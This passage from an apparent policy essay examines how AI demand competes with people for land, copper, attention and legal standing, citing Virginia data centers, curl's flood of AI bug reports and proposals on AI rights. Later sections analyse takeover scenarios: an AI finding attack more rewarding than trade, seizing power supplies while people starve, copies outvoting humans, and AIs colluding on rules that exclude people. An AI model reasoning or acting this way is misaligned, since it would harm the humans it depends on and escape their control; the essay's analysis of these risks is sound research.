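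The writer Andy Masley makes a stronger case for the same view, arguing that housing shortages are worst in and around built-up cities, where rules against dense building limit construction more than a lack of raw land does. Data centers mostly go to the edges of metropolitan areas. His argument is probably right for the country as a whole. But in Loudoun and Prince William, data centers accounted for 20% to 30% of all land development between 2013 and 2021, according to JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia*, a 2024 report by the state legislature's auditors. JLARC adds that some of this land would otherwise have gone to housing, shops or warehouses.

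### Owners who don't want to sell

People who own land are in a much better position than people who want to buy it. A developer has offered the owners of about 150 homes in Ashburn, Loudoun County, $4.4 million an acre for a 130-acre site, according to Northern Virginia Magazine's *Data Center Developer Offers Ashburn Homeowners $4.4 Million Per Acre*. Split equally, the total would come to about $3.8 million per home, five times the region's median home price.

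Landowners can also refuse to sell. GlobeSt's *Some farmers are rejecting massive data center buyouts* (2026) quotes a landowner named Huddleston, who told developers, "Leave me alone, I'm satisfied." Mervin Raudabaugh, an 85-year-old Pennsylvania farmer, turned down $15 million for 261 acres and took $2 million from a trust that will preserve the farmland, according to AgWeb's *Land Rush*. These owners are like the Bengal peasants who had enough rice of their own, because no rise in price can force them out.

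Rising land values may increase property taxes, which hurts owners who have land but little cash, although many states tax farmland on its value for farming. Utilities can also use eminent domain, the legal power to take or cross private land in return for compensation, to build power lines. Masley considers this the one serious land problem that data centers cause.

Neighbours who stay may have to live with years of construction and a constant hum. Their homes don't seem to have lost value so far. Schar School's *Home Prices Are Higher When the House Is Near a Data Center* (2025) describes a study of 2023 sales in northern Virginia, where homes closer to data centers sold for more. The researchers suspected that homes and data centers benefit from the same roads and other infrastructure, so the study doesn't show that data centers raise home prices. Housing was also so scarce that buyers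 had little choice.

### Why most land isn't contested

A large data center needs flat ground, fiber-optic cable and a connection to high-voltage power lines with spare capacity. In *How Much of the United States Can Still Host New Hyperscale Data* (2026), Milan Janosov divided the 48 contiguous states into 4,348 hexagons and found that only 40 contained hyperscale data centers, the very large ones that serve companies such as Google. He then looked for other hexagons with similar terrain, climate and power infrastructure, leaving out protected land. He scored each hexagon by the lower of its environmental and power scores, so a cool climate couldn't make up for a missing power line. He estimated that the country could host 24 to 78 gigawatts of hyperscale capacity in total.

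This limit applies to the way companies build now. They can also build new power lines, or put AI training in places too remote for services that need a fast response. Janosov estimates existing hyperscale use at 4.5 to 5 gigawatts, which he calls a lower bound, and JLARC counts about 5 gigawatts for data centers of all kinds in Virginia alone.

Zoning further limits where data centers can go. In some zones, a Virginia landowner can build one "by right", without special approval. Elsewhere the owner needs a special permit or a rezoning, which elected officials can refuse. Loudoun County has ended by-right approval on most of its large available parcels. A property executive told Virginia Business that the county still has "tons of land undeveloped" but little where a data center would be legal.

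The scarce resource in Loudoun is therefore land with a grid connection and permission to build. A new power line or a vote can increase the supply of such land, even though the total amount of land is fixed.

### The Digital Gateway

The Prince William Digital Gateway would have put as many as 37 data centers on about 2,100 acres beside Manassas National Battlefield Park, a Civil War site. The idea came partly from local landowners who wanted to sell to data center developers and approached members of the county board in late 2020, according to All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia's future* (2026). The board changed its long-term plan for the area in November 2022 and rezoned the land in December 2023, after a public hearing of about 27 hours.

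Residents and the American Battlefield Trust sued. A circuit court judge voided the rezonings in August 2025, and the Virginia Court of Appeals upheld that decision on 31 March 2026 (Andrews, *Virginia Appeals Court upholds block on Prince William Digital Gateway project*, 2026). The county had broken public notice rules, which cover matters such as when it must advertise a hearing and make documents available. These mistakes made the approvals invalid from the start, according to *Digital Gateway in Jeopardy* (2026), a summary by the law firm Williams Mullen.

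The county board then dropped out of the case. One developer, Compass, abandoned its campus of more than 800 acres, according to Bloomberg Government's *Giant Data Center Project in Virginia Upended by Clerical Error* (2026). The other, QTS, withdrew its appeal to the Virginia Supreme Court on 2 July 2026, which ended the project, according to Potomac Local News' *QTS Withdraws Supreme Court Appeal, Ending Proposed Digital Gateway Data Center Project* (2026).

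The developers had the money to buy the land and many owners wanted to sell, but people who owned none of the site stopped the data centers in court. The courts objected to how the hearing was advertised and didn't decide that homes or a battlefield mattered more than servers. They left the change to the long-term plan in place, so a willing county board could advertise a new hearing properly and vote again.

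On 7 July the Prince William County board unanimously rejected another plan, covering nearly 2,000 acres, according to WTOP News' *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans* (2026). Two companies have sued Loudoun County for rejecting their applications, one for a data center and one for a substation, as Key reports in *Two companies sue Loudoun County over denied data center and substation applications* (2026). Local refusals may also move demand elsewhere. JLARC found developers turning to other Virginia counties as land and permission became harder to get in the north.

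### A small area with a large power supply

Data centers take up very little of the world's land. TechTarget multiplies 10,000 data centers by 40 acres each to get 400,000 acres, or about 1,600 square kilometres. Masley expects US data centers alone to occupy 1,400 square miles, about 3,600 square kilometres, by 2028. These estimates are hard to reconcile, and Masley's looks high. Virginia's data centers draw about 5,050 megawatts on 7,200 acres, or 173 watts per square metre. At that density, the 55 gigawatts he expects US data centers to need in 2028 would fit on about 320 square kilometres.

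| Land | Square kilometres | Compared with world cropland |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia's data centers, 2024 | 29 | 0.0002% |
| All data centers, TechTarget's estimate | 1,600 | 0.01% |
| US data centers in 2028, Masley's estimate | 3,600 | 0.02% |
| Solar farms averaging 1,000 GW | 100,000 | 0.6% |
| US towns and cities | about 280,000 | 1.8% |
| World cropland | about 16 million | 100% |

Even Masley's estimate for data center land is only about 1.3% of the area of US towns and cities. So the overlap with housing is tiny nationally, though it is large in two Virginia counties.

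Generating electricity for data centers can take up far more land than the data centers themselves, an indirect effect that *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) also points out. Masley's figures imply that a solar farm produces 10 to 13 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night and including the gaps between panels. At 10 watts, supplying an average of 1,000 gigawatts (10¹² watts) would take 10¹¹ square metres, or 100,000 square kilometres, about the size of South Korea. The data centers using that power would need less than 6,000 square kilometres at Virginia's density.

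Supplying that power around the clock would take batteries and, by Masley's estimate, 1.5 to 3 times as many panels. The panels could then cover 300,000 square kilometres, an area equal to nearly 2% of world cropland. Some could go on roofs or in deserts, but farmland is often flat, cleared and close to power lines. Conservation experts told JLARC that solar farms were the main threat to Virginia's farmland and undeveloped land. Nuclear plants would need much less space, about 4,000 square kilometres for 1,000 gigawatts at Masley's figure of about an acre per megawatt.

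A thousand gigawatts of solar power would therefore leave nearly all farmland untouched. But a buyer that started with 100,000 square kilometres and kept doubling its land use would cover an area equal to all the world's cropland after a little over seven doublings.

### When panels pay better than food

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes how competition for land could kill people without anyone intending it. In the scenario, robots gain legal rights, take over nearly all paid work and become the main producers and buyers of goods. People lose most of their income and political power. In one region after another, covering farmland with solar panels and other equipment for machines becomes more profitable than growing food. Food runs short, and most of the people still alive starve or die from other effects of the machine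 economy. The paper presents this as a preventable possibility, not a forecast.

A rough calculation shows what people would have to pay to keep the land. At 10 watts per square metre, a hectare of solar farm produces 876 megawatt-hours a year, worth about $26,000 at $30 per megawatt-hour. A good hectare of grain yields about 8 tonnes, worth $1,600 at $200 a tonne. Most of the solar income now pays for the panels, so the landowner gets far less than $26,000. If machines made panels almost for free, the landowner could keep nearly all of the income.

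Eight tonnes of grain contain enough calories for about 35 people, who could together match the machines' bid by paying about $750 each a year. The 2,700 to 3,000 square metres that a decent life requires would cost one person $7,000 to $8,000 a year. Many people in rich countries could afford that today, but not someone who had lost their wages and owned nothing. The danger in the scenario therefore depends less on how profitable solar panels are than on whether people have lost their income and political power. A farmer who kept enough land could still eat, as long as the law protected the farm from seizure and from the pollution that Critch and Tsimerman also imagine.

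As farmland disappeared, demand for food would also raise food prices and lead some owners to return to farming, but only if hungry people had money to spend. Likewise, in economic models with a fixed factor such as land, higher bids change who uses the land but don't create more of it.

### Copper

Data centers and home builders also compete for materials and workers. Neil Koebl, a builder in Georgia, told Parker that Amazon puts more wire into one building than he has put into every house he ever built. Much of that wire is copper. A commonly cited figure for copper use is 27 tonnes per megawatt, based on a Microsoft data center near Chicago.

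At that rate, building 20 gigawatts of data centers a year would take 540,000 tonnes of copper, about 2% of the roughly 28 million tonnes of refined copper the world uses each year. Substations, transformers and underground cables would add to this, but long overhead power lines mostly use aluminium. The mining company BHP forecast in 2025 that data centers' copper use would rise about sixfold by 2050, to 3 million tonnes a year. Mining companies benefit from such expectations, but even 3 million tonnes would be a modest share of a growing market.

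Copper passed $13,000 a tonne for the first time in January 2026, up from about $9,000 in January 2025. Data centers contributed to the rise, but so did accidents that cut output at several large mines and traders who were moving metal to the United States ahead of possible tariffs.

The higher copper price adds little to the cost of a data center. At $13,000 a tonne, 27 tonnes of copper cost about $350,000 per megawatt. Axios' *The data center era that's reshaping America* (2026) puts the cost of a 62-megawatt project at $2.1 billion to $2.4 billion, so copper makes up about 1% of it. A typical American house contains about 200 kilograms of copper, which cost roughly $800 more than a year earlier. That is far less than the land for a house costs in Loudoun, but the increase would be a greater burden for a poor country extending its power grid to millions of people.

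New mines, recycling and substitution can all ease a copper shortage, but new mines often take 15 years or more to go from discovery to production. Recycling provides about a third of the copper that manufacturers use, and higher prices encourage more scrap collection. Buyers can also switch to aluminium. An aluminium wire needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper wire to carry current equally well, but it weighs half as much and costs far less. Because the wire is thicker, it suits power cables better than crowded server racks.

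Recycling helps satiable agents much more than growing ones. Suppose copper equipment lasts 30 years and recyclers recover 90% of the metal. Agents that keep the same amount of equipment need mined copper for only a tenth of their replacements. If agents instead install 10% more every year, they install 17 times as much now as 30 years ago. The old equipment supplies only about 5% of the copper they need, and nearly all the rest has to come from mines.

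People can increase the copper supply by mining new deposits and poorer ores, whereas the Earth's surface area is fixed. They can use land more intensively, for example by building upward or putting solar panels on roofs, but a field covered by panels grows little or no grain while the panels are there.

### Whether people's atoms are worth taking

The atoms in human bodies would give an AI only a weak motive to harm people. This is the motive, taken literally, in Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that an AI needn't hate people to be dangerous, because they are made of atoms it could use for something else. Humanity weighs about 400 million tonnes, roughly one part in 65 billion of the Earth's crust. The air contains more than 10,000 times as much carbon as all human bodies. Those bodies contain about 800 tonnes of copper, enough for one 30-megawatt data center.

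The land that people depend on is a much larger resource than their bodies. A decent life for today's 8.2 billion people would take 22 to 25 million square kilometres, about a sixth of the Earth's land. An agent that wanted every atom in the crust would eventually take human bodies too, but it would probably take the farmland long before that.

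## Human attention: music, bug reports and peer review

An agent may have a use for people's attention even if it has none for their atoms or farmland. In 1971 the economist Herbert Simon pointed out that information consumes the attention of the people who receive it, so attention becomes scarcer as information becomes more plentiful. Even if a machine writes a report in seconds, a hundred people who each take ten minutes to read it will spend almost 17 hours in total.

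The supply of human attention barely grows. If 8.2 billion people are awake for 16 hours a day, they have about 131 billion waking hours a day, and the population is growing by less than 1% a year. Higher pay can move those hours from one use to another but can't increase the total. The supply of expert attention might even shrink. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that people become experts by first doing routine work, which AI is taking over.

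People need attention from other people, such as a parent or a doctor. A satiable AI may also need people to give it instructions, approve its work or buy what it makes. One minute of approval a day is very little for one instance, but a billion instances would need 16.7 million hours a day, which is all the waking time of about a million people. An expanding seller can always use more buyers.

Ownership protects people less here than it did in Bengal. A peasant could eat his own rice, but people who need an audience depend on other people's waking hours and can't substitute the hours they own.

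### Ninety thousand songs a day

The music streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content Deezer* (Wendel, 2026). On peak days they make up more than half of all uploads. Listening to one day's tracks, at three minutes each, would take one person about 281 days of waking time. Yet all the AI tracks on the service together get only 1% to 3% of plays.

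Even that figure exaggerates how much people listen to AI tracks. Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. If that were still true, real listening to AI music would be as little as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. Streaming services usually divide a pool of royalties according to how often each track is played, so someone who uploads songs and has software play them can take money from musicians without anyone listening. Deezer excludes the plays it identifies as fake when it calculates royalties.

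Deezer also limits how many people come across AI tracks. It began using a detection tool in early 2025, and by August 2026 it had removed over 42 million AI tracks from its automatic recommendations and editors' playlists. It labels the tracks and plans to let users hide them from search results by the end of 2026. It also intends to delete tracks linked to fraud or that nobody has played for months (Belfiore, 2026, *Deezer*). Most listeners couldn't do this sorting themselves. In a blind test with two AI songs and one human song, 97% of people couldn't tell the difference.

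It's hard to know how much of the low listening is due to the filter. Uploads of AI tracks rose from 10,000 a day to 75,000 in just over a year, according to The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026). Deezer gave their share of streams as 1% to 3% in both April and October 2026, so the share could have tripled within that range. Even without a filter, a new song by an unknown person would usually get few plays, because it competes with decades of familiar music.

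Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that nearly 57% of the 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October already had at least one AI track in their playlists. As a rough comparison, 74% of streaming users in the survey thought they had none. A single AI track in a library of hundreds takes up very little listening time, so AI music could reach most listeners and still get hardly any of their attention.

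Deezer's figures could also be too low. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the tool could detect only songs from certain generators and that uploaders could evade it. Deezer says the tool now works more broadly. Deezer also sells the technology to other companies, which gives it a reason to emphasize the problem.

Musicians who need only a small audience benefit from this filter as long as Deezer chooses to run it. Another service might prefer to recommend AI music if it could pay less for that music.

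### Reports that nobody can safely ignore

A listener can skip a song without hearing it, but the maintainers of a widely used program can't safely skip a report of a security hole. The best-documented case is curl, a free tool for transferring data that has perhaps 30 billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions. No company owns the project, but support contracts pay for some of its maintainers to work full time. In 2025 its security team had seven members, who needed hours to days to assess a report, according to Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and leader (*From suspicion to published curl CVE*, 2025).

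From 2019, curl paid a bounty to people who found vulnerabilities. Chatbots then made it easy to report vulnerabilities that didn't exist. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, examines a report about a nonexistent function and a crash that never happened. The project ended the bounty on 31 January 2026. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), a post on Stenberg's blog (daniel.haxx.se), describes this as an attempt to reduce "terror reporting".

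Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that the fake reports practically disappeared that spring, but the workload grew. AI tools had become good at finding real bugs, and people kept sending reports without being paid. The table assumes that each report takes the team four hours, near the low end of Stenberg's range.

| Period | New reports | Hours of work per week |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 3 to 4 a week | 12 to 16 |
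| May 2026 | more than 1 a day | over 28 |
| Several days in October 2026 | about 10 a day | 280 |

At the October rate, assessing reports would fill the working week of seven people. Accurate reports also take longer to handle than invented ones. A maintainer can close an invented report on seeing that the function it describes doesn't exist. For a real vulnerability, daniel.haxx.se's *The pressure* (2026) lists several further jobs, including writing a patch, finding out when the bug first appeared and explaining the problem to the public.

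Producing reports costs very little by comparison. Stenberg's slides quote an example from the security company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000 in wages, about 400 times as much as the scan. Contrast sells security products, so it may have picked an extreme case, but curl has had the same kind of problem.

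In November, Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three more weren't bugs, and the last report was completely wrong, with a suggested fix that would have created the vulnerability it described. Although 41 reports identified real problems, people had to assess all 45 to find the five most important ones. Nearly two weeks later, 11 of the bugs still needed fixing, and nobody had analysed another 23 that the service had listed separately as ordinary bugs.

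This work does make curl safer, since an attacker could have found the same bugs. Some AI users also help maintain it. Engineers at the security company Aisle have found 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities and written several dozen changes to its code, according to *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026). But most reports don't include a fix, and the number of maintainers is growing more slowly than the number of reports.

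Sending curl a vulnerability report is free, so price can't limit how many reports compete for the team's attention. The team can't simply turn reports away, because ignoring a real vulnerability would endanger users. Since 26 October, it has asked people to report less serious vulnerabilities in public, so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026) concedes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws. The team has also become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability.

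Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* explains another rule, which limits each contributor to two open pull requests (proposed changes to the code), whether or not they use AI. This rule favours contributors who want little, because it delays someone with 50 changes to offer but hardly affects someone with one. Small buyers had no such advantage over large ones in the markets for electricity and memory. But a limit per contributor works only if the project can tell contributors apart. An expanding agent that could open 25 accounts, or run 25 copies of itself, could submit all 50 changes at once.

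### Referees and proof checkers

Academic conferences ask researchers to review one another's papers, usually without pay. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, had about 21,600 submissions to its main track in 2025 and about 20,500 reviewers. If each paper gets four reviews, the average reviewer has to write just over four. A conference can require authors to review, so that the number of reviewers grows with the number of authors. But if AI let each author submit three papers instead of one, each reviewer would still have three times as much to read.

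Mathematics had a sudden increase of this kind on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems. It withdrew three within a day because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results took about three hours of computing on average. Having two referees spend 40 hours each on every manuscript would take nearly 58,000 hours, or about 32 years of full-time work for one person.

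However, about 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a programming language that can check every step of a proof. This removes the most laborious part of a referee's job, but Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that someone still has to confirm that the theorem in the code matches the one in the paper.

For example, Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A careless Lean version that also allowed zero would be false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of that version, but in other cases a similar slip could produce a true statement that is much easier to prove than the intended one. Sometimes the code isn't meant to cover the whole paper. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main result. Xena reports no reason to think that the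 other proofs will fail these checks, but says that nobody has finished checking many of them.

Comparing the statements can take a lot of reading. The company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Its statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of code, and about 5,600 of those lines contain the crucial definitions. A mathematician who read only those definitions and left the rest to Lean would read about 2% of the code.

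Checking proofs in Lean also takes computing power. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines, and Xena's author couldn't check it until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Machine checking therefore reduces the demand for human attention partly by increasing the demand for memory chips.

### When a machine can read instead

Simon also proposed that a machine saves attention only if it takes in more information than it gives out to people. Lean easily passes this test, because it reads millions of lines and returns a verdict. Deezer's detector also passes, since it turns 90,000 songs into labels. A vulnerability scanner takes in far more than it gives out too, but people weren't going to reread much of that code, so the scanner adds to their workload now, although it may save them from a worse emergency later.

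A second program could screen the scanner's findings. At four hours each, curl's 45 reports would take people 180 hours to assess. If the screener forwarded only the five real vulnerabilities, and people also checked one in ten of the other 40 to make sure the screener was working, they would spend 36 hours. They could deal with the ordinary bugs when they had time.

Those savings depend on the screener being right. Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI checking another AI's work may share its blind spots, which gives people false confidence. Checking a small sample would probably miss a rare but serious mistake. Lean largely avoids this problem because it applies fixed rules instead of judging whether a proof looks convincing. Deciding whether a bug in curl endangers anyone requires knowing how people use the program, and Stenberg says AI tools are still weak at this.

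AI readers could also become customers. A person's AI assistant might compare a thousand products and show its owner three, so that sellers compete for the assistant's computing time instead of the owner's time. This enlarges the pool of attention available to sellers who only want a sale, but it doesn't help a musician who wants people to hear a song. The software behind fraudulent streams can already play music all day with no person listening.

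### When only a person will do

Some kinds of attention lose their value if a machine provides them. A friend's attention matters partly because a particular person chose to spend time that they could have spent elsewhere. An AI companion may comfort lonely people, which could be a real gain for those with no one else to talk to. But it can also take up time that people would otherwise have spent with a friend. A company that wanted people to talk to its companions as much as possible would be competing with their friends and families for that time.

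Democratic consent also has to come from people. If an AI could predict every vote correctly, a government would know what its citizens wanted, but the citizens wouldn't have agreed to anything. Agreement takes time because people have to understand what they are agreeing to. If AIs proposed a thousand laws a week and each took ten minutes to understand, a voter would need about 167 of the week's 168 hours to consider them all.

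Voters already leave most of this work to elected representatives, but representatives, judges and court staff also have limited hours. AI readers could summarize the proposals and point out the ones that affect a particular voter. The voter would then need far less time, but still enough to notice misleading summaries and choose a different reader.

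## Legal standing: property, votes and court time

A legal person is anyone or anything that can hold rights and duties. Companies are legal persons, and AIs could one day be too. Registering a new company takes nothing away from existing ones. But some rights are rival, meaning that one holder's use leaves less for others. When someone gains the vote, every other vote counts for slightly less. While a judge hears one case, other cases wait. A property right lets its owner exclude everyone else from land or a machine. People could therefore lose almost nothing or a great deal if AIs gain legal standing, depending on which rights come with it.

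### Contracts as an alternative to fighting

Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose three main rights for AIs whose goals conflict with people's: to make contracts, to own property and to sue anyone who wrongfully harms them. Companies already have all three. These rights are meant to protect people, whether or not AIs can suffer.

The argument starts from a game with invented payoffs. If people and an AI leave each other alone, each side gets 3,000. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, although both would get more if neither did. A peace treaty wouldn't help, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it.

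Courts can enforce small contracts, however. An AI might invent a vaccine in return for computing time and then make another deal. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 deals both have more than the 5,000 they could have gained by attacking. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking too, so trade depends on each side believing that the other prefers it to attacking.

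Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and suggest that including it would only increase the number of deals needed. That is true only for patient agents. If each deal is worth 0.06% less than the one before, endless trade is worth only 3 / 0.0006 = 5,000. With one deal a day, this is a discount rate of about 20% a year, and an AI with a higher rate would prefer to attack.

A satiable AI has less to gain from attacking. Suppose the payoffs are in dollars and the AI has Forethought's utility curve with α at 0.01. After 234 deals it has $702 and 99.9% of its maximum utility. If it can wait that long, an attack makes sense only when the chance of success is above 99.9%.

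Trade also requires people to have something to sell, which they might even if AIs do every job better. Suppose a lawyer earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Doing them would cost her $500 in fees, so she pays an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long. An AI that is short of chips might likewise pay people to look after its servers, because people don't need chips to live.

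People and AIs both need energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would do better to seize the power supply and let people starve. Peace through trade therefore depends on how much AIs and people need the same resources. Salib and Goldstein hope that a very capable AI would build fusion reactors and end its energy shortage. However, more energy would also let it run more chips, and data center operators already bid for both.

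They think some rights would make people less safe, so they oppose letting AIs copy or improve themselves freely, or giving them broad privacy. They have no firm view on votes, but point out that US courts enforce the contracts of foreign companies, which can't vote. They would also let courts stop recognizing an AI's property if the AI used its wealth to become more dangerous to people.

### A queue for judges

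A contract protects a small party only if someone will hear its case in time. Suppose a court has ten judges who each spend 1,200 hours a year in hearings, and a typical case takes three hours. The court can then decide 4,000 cases a year.

| New cases per year | Backlog after five years | Wait for a new case |
|---|---|---|
| 3,800 | None | Short |
| 4,180 (10% more) | 900 | 2.7 months |
| 7,600 (twice as many) | 18,000 | 4.5 years |

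AI could lengthen the queue for court time even without having any rights of its own. Someone who can't afford a lawyer can ask a chatbot to draft a claim in minutes. Many of these people will have good claims they couldn't have brought before, so a court can't dismiss the extra filings as junk, just as curl's maintainers can't ignore accurate bug reports.

If AIs could sue, even rare disputes would produce many cases. If a million AIs each made 1,000 contracts a year and one contract in 100,000 led to a lawsuit, there would be 10,000 new cases a year, more than twice what this court can handle. A large company with thousands of contracts can wait years for one judgment, but a satiable AI whose only electricity supplier has broken its contract can't, and neither can a person who needs unpaid wages to buy food.

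Automated arbitration could settle disputes between AIs and leave judges free for people. A court could also charge each party a low fee for its first case and more for each further one, which would favour those who rarely sue. But the court would have to know whether 10,000 claimants were separate parties or copies of one agent.

### Counting AIs by what they own

*How to Count AIs* deals with this problem. In its main example, an AI assistant starts 17 copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection and consults AIs from other companies. One of these AIs illegally uses a defence contractor's network, and nobody can tell which one, or how many separate agents took part.

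Arbel and colleagues propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that people own and AIs run. It could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A public record would name its owners. The law would treat an action as the A-corp's only if it carried the A-corp's digital key. The AI that manages the company could give other AIs limited permissions, such as letting one copy spend up to $100.

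Copying brings no extra wealth under this system. If an A-corp has $1,000 and its AI makes a million copies, they all have to run on the same $1,000. At $100 per copy per day, that would run one copy for ten days or ten copies for one day. The manager also has a reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, since others could spend the money on something else. The A-corp's resources therefore mark where one agent ends and another begins, although an A-corp can grow, or run out of money and compute and "die".

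Even a satiable AI would have a reason to save. Running it at $100 a day costs $36,500 a year, so an A-corp earning 5% a year on its investments would need $730,000 to cover that cost without the AI working. But the A-corp belongs to a person, who could presumably take the money out or close the company, as other company owners can, so the AI wouldn't own its savings the way Bengal's peasants owned their rice.

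A-corps solve the counting problem only if the law counts their owners too. Otherwise, one person could register 10,000 A-corps and bring 10,000 cheap first cases.

Arbel and colleagues also favour limited liability, under which owners normally lose no more than they put in. If an A-corp with $10,000 causes $1 million of damage, the victim might recover only $10,000. Courts can sometimes make owners pay more, for example if they gave the company too little money for the risks it took. Arbel and colleagues leave open a switch to unlimited liability if limited liability works badly.

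### When copies can vote

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider AIs that might deserve the same treatment as people, perhaps because they are conscious. If such AIs had equal votes and could copy themselves, they would soon control elections. After n doublings, a single AI becomes 2ⁿ copies, which outnumber H human voters once n exceeds log₂ H. The table assumes 200 million human voters and copies that all vote the same way.

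| What the copies could do | Copies needed | Doublings from one copy | Time, doubling monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a 52% to 48% vote among people | over 8 million | 23 | 1 year 11 months |
| Outvote everyone else | over 200 million | 28 | 2 years 4 months |
| Hold two-thirds of all votes | over 400 million | 29 | 2 years 5 months |

A model with a million copies already running would need only eight doublings to outvote everyone. Each copy would need to run only long enough to vote. At $100 a day per copy, running 8.4 million copies for one hour each would cost about $35 million, and that many votes could reverse a close result.

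A majority could vote to change property law or to pay itself benefits. Paying people and AIs equal benefits would be a problem even if AIs had no votes. A basic income of $1,000 a month for 200 million people costs $200 billion a month. If 1.8 billion AIs also qualified, the same budget would provide $100 a month each, which might be plenty for an AI but too little for a person to live on. Giving the money to whoever would benefit most could leave people with even less. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year.

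Modest wants don't solve this problem. If 268 million satiable AIs voted only to have the public pay their running costs, the bill would be about $9.8 trillion a year.

Shulman and Bostrom ask what a country would do if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. It would probably limit births or require parents to put up enough money to support each child. If it applied the second rule to AIs and demanded $730,000 per copy, the 8.4 million copies would cost $6.1 trillion instead of $35 million. That cost would stop most vote buyers, but not a sufficiently rich growth-maximizer.

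They also suggest that anyone who makes copies should share one vote with them. If a voter made 999 copies, each of the 1,000 would have a thousandth of a vote, so copying would bring no extra political power. But a company has no vote to share, so the AIs it created would get none, even if they had strong moral claims. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that support any cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds.

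### Laws against AI personhood

Some US states have ruled out legal personhood for AI in advance. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Tennessee's legislature passed a similar bill in April 2026, as JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reports, and the governor signed it, according to AI Law Wiki's *Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026).

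Oklahoma came close to denying AI personhood. Its House of Representatives voted 94 to 2 in March for a bill by Cody Maynard, who said AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would", quoted in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. The bill's last recorded action was on 21 April, according to Legilist's *HB 3546* (2026). By June, Oklahoma had passed almost no AI regulation, and Maynard was considering new versions of some of his ideas, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026).

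The Regulatory Review reports that Maynard wanted to stop companies from blaming their AI for accidents. Other bills had little to do with AI. After voters in Everett, Washington, gave a river legal rights, a state representative proposed banning legal status for many nonhuman things, including AI, the weather and atmospheric gases. The Regulatory Review objects that none of these laws or bills has an expiry date or requires lawmakers to consider new scientific evidence. The Nonhuman Rights Project has challenged Utah's law in court, and the case was still pending in June.

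Denying AIs personhood blocks the rights that Salib and Goldstein propose, but it might not block A-corps, because the legal person would be a company with human owners. Ohio's bill could be a bigger obstacle to A-corps. It would bar AI systems from having legal rights as managers as well as property owners, according to *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump's Opposition*. Delaware, where many large US companies are registered, already requires company directors to be human.

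A public list of A-corp owners would partly address Maynard's worry about companies blaming their AI, but limited liability could bring the problem back. All these bans leave a satiable AI unable to own what it needs, so it has to rely on a person or company to provide it.

### Whether property law would keep protecting people

If AIs come to own most of the economy, people may have to live on what they already own. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson compares this to retiring abroad. Retirees need affordable goods and neighbours who don't steal, but they don't need to share their neighbours' values or have skills to sell. Hanson argues that people could live comfortably on their "retirement income" if AIs settle their own disputes under the same property law.

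*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* replies that AIs that wanted people to be happy would be far better for people than AIs that only traded fairly. This is a good reason to want more than law, but it doesn't show that law would fail.

Hanson's argument works only if people already own enough of the right things, such as farmland or a power source. Otherwise, prices could rise faster than the income from their savings, as they rose faster than wages in Bengal. Hanson also concedes that people might have reason to worry about newcomers who could outvote them or who crowd the same hiking trails.

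AIs must also be unable to take people's property without endangering their own. Rulers have sometimes robbed one group while leaving others' property rights intact. Salib and Goldstein mention Edward I of England, who expelled the country's Jews when loans came due. English courts kept enforcing debts between Christians. An AI might be reluctant to set such a precedent if it expected newer models to overtake it. But AIs could agree on a rule that protects every AI, however weak, but not people.

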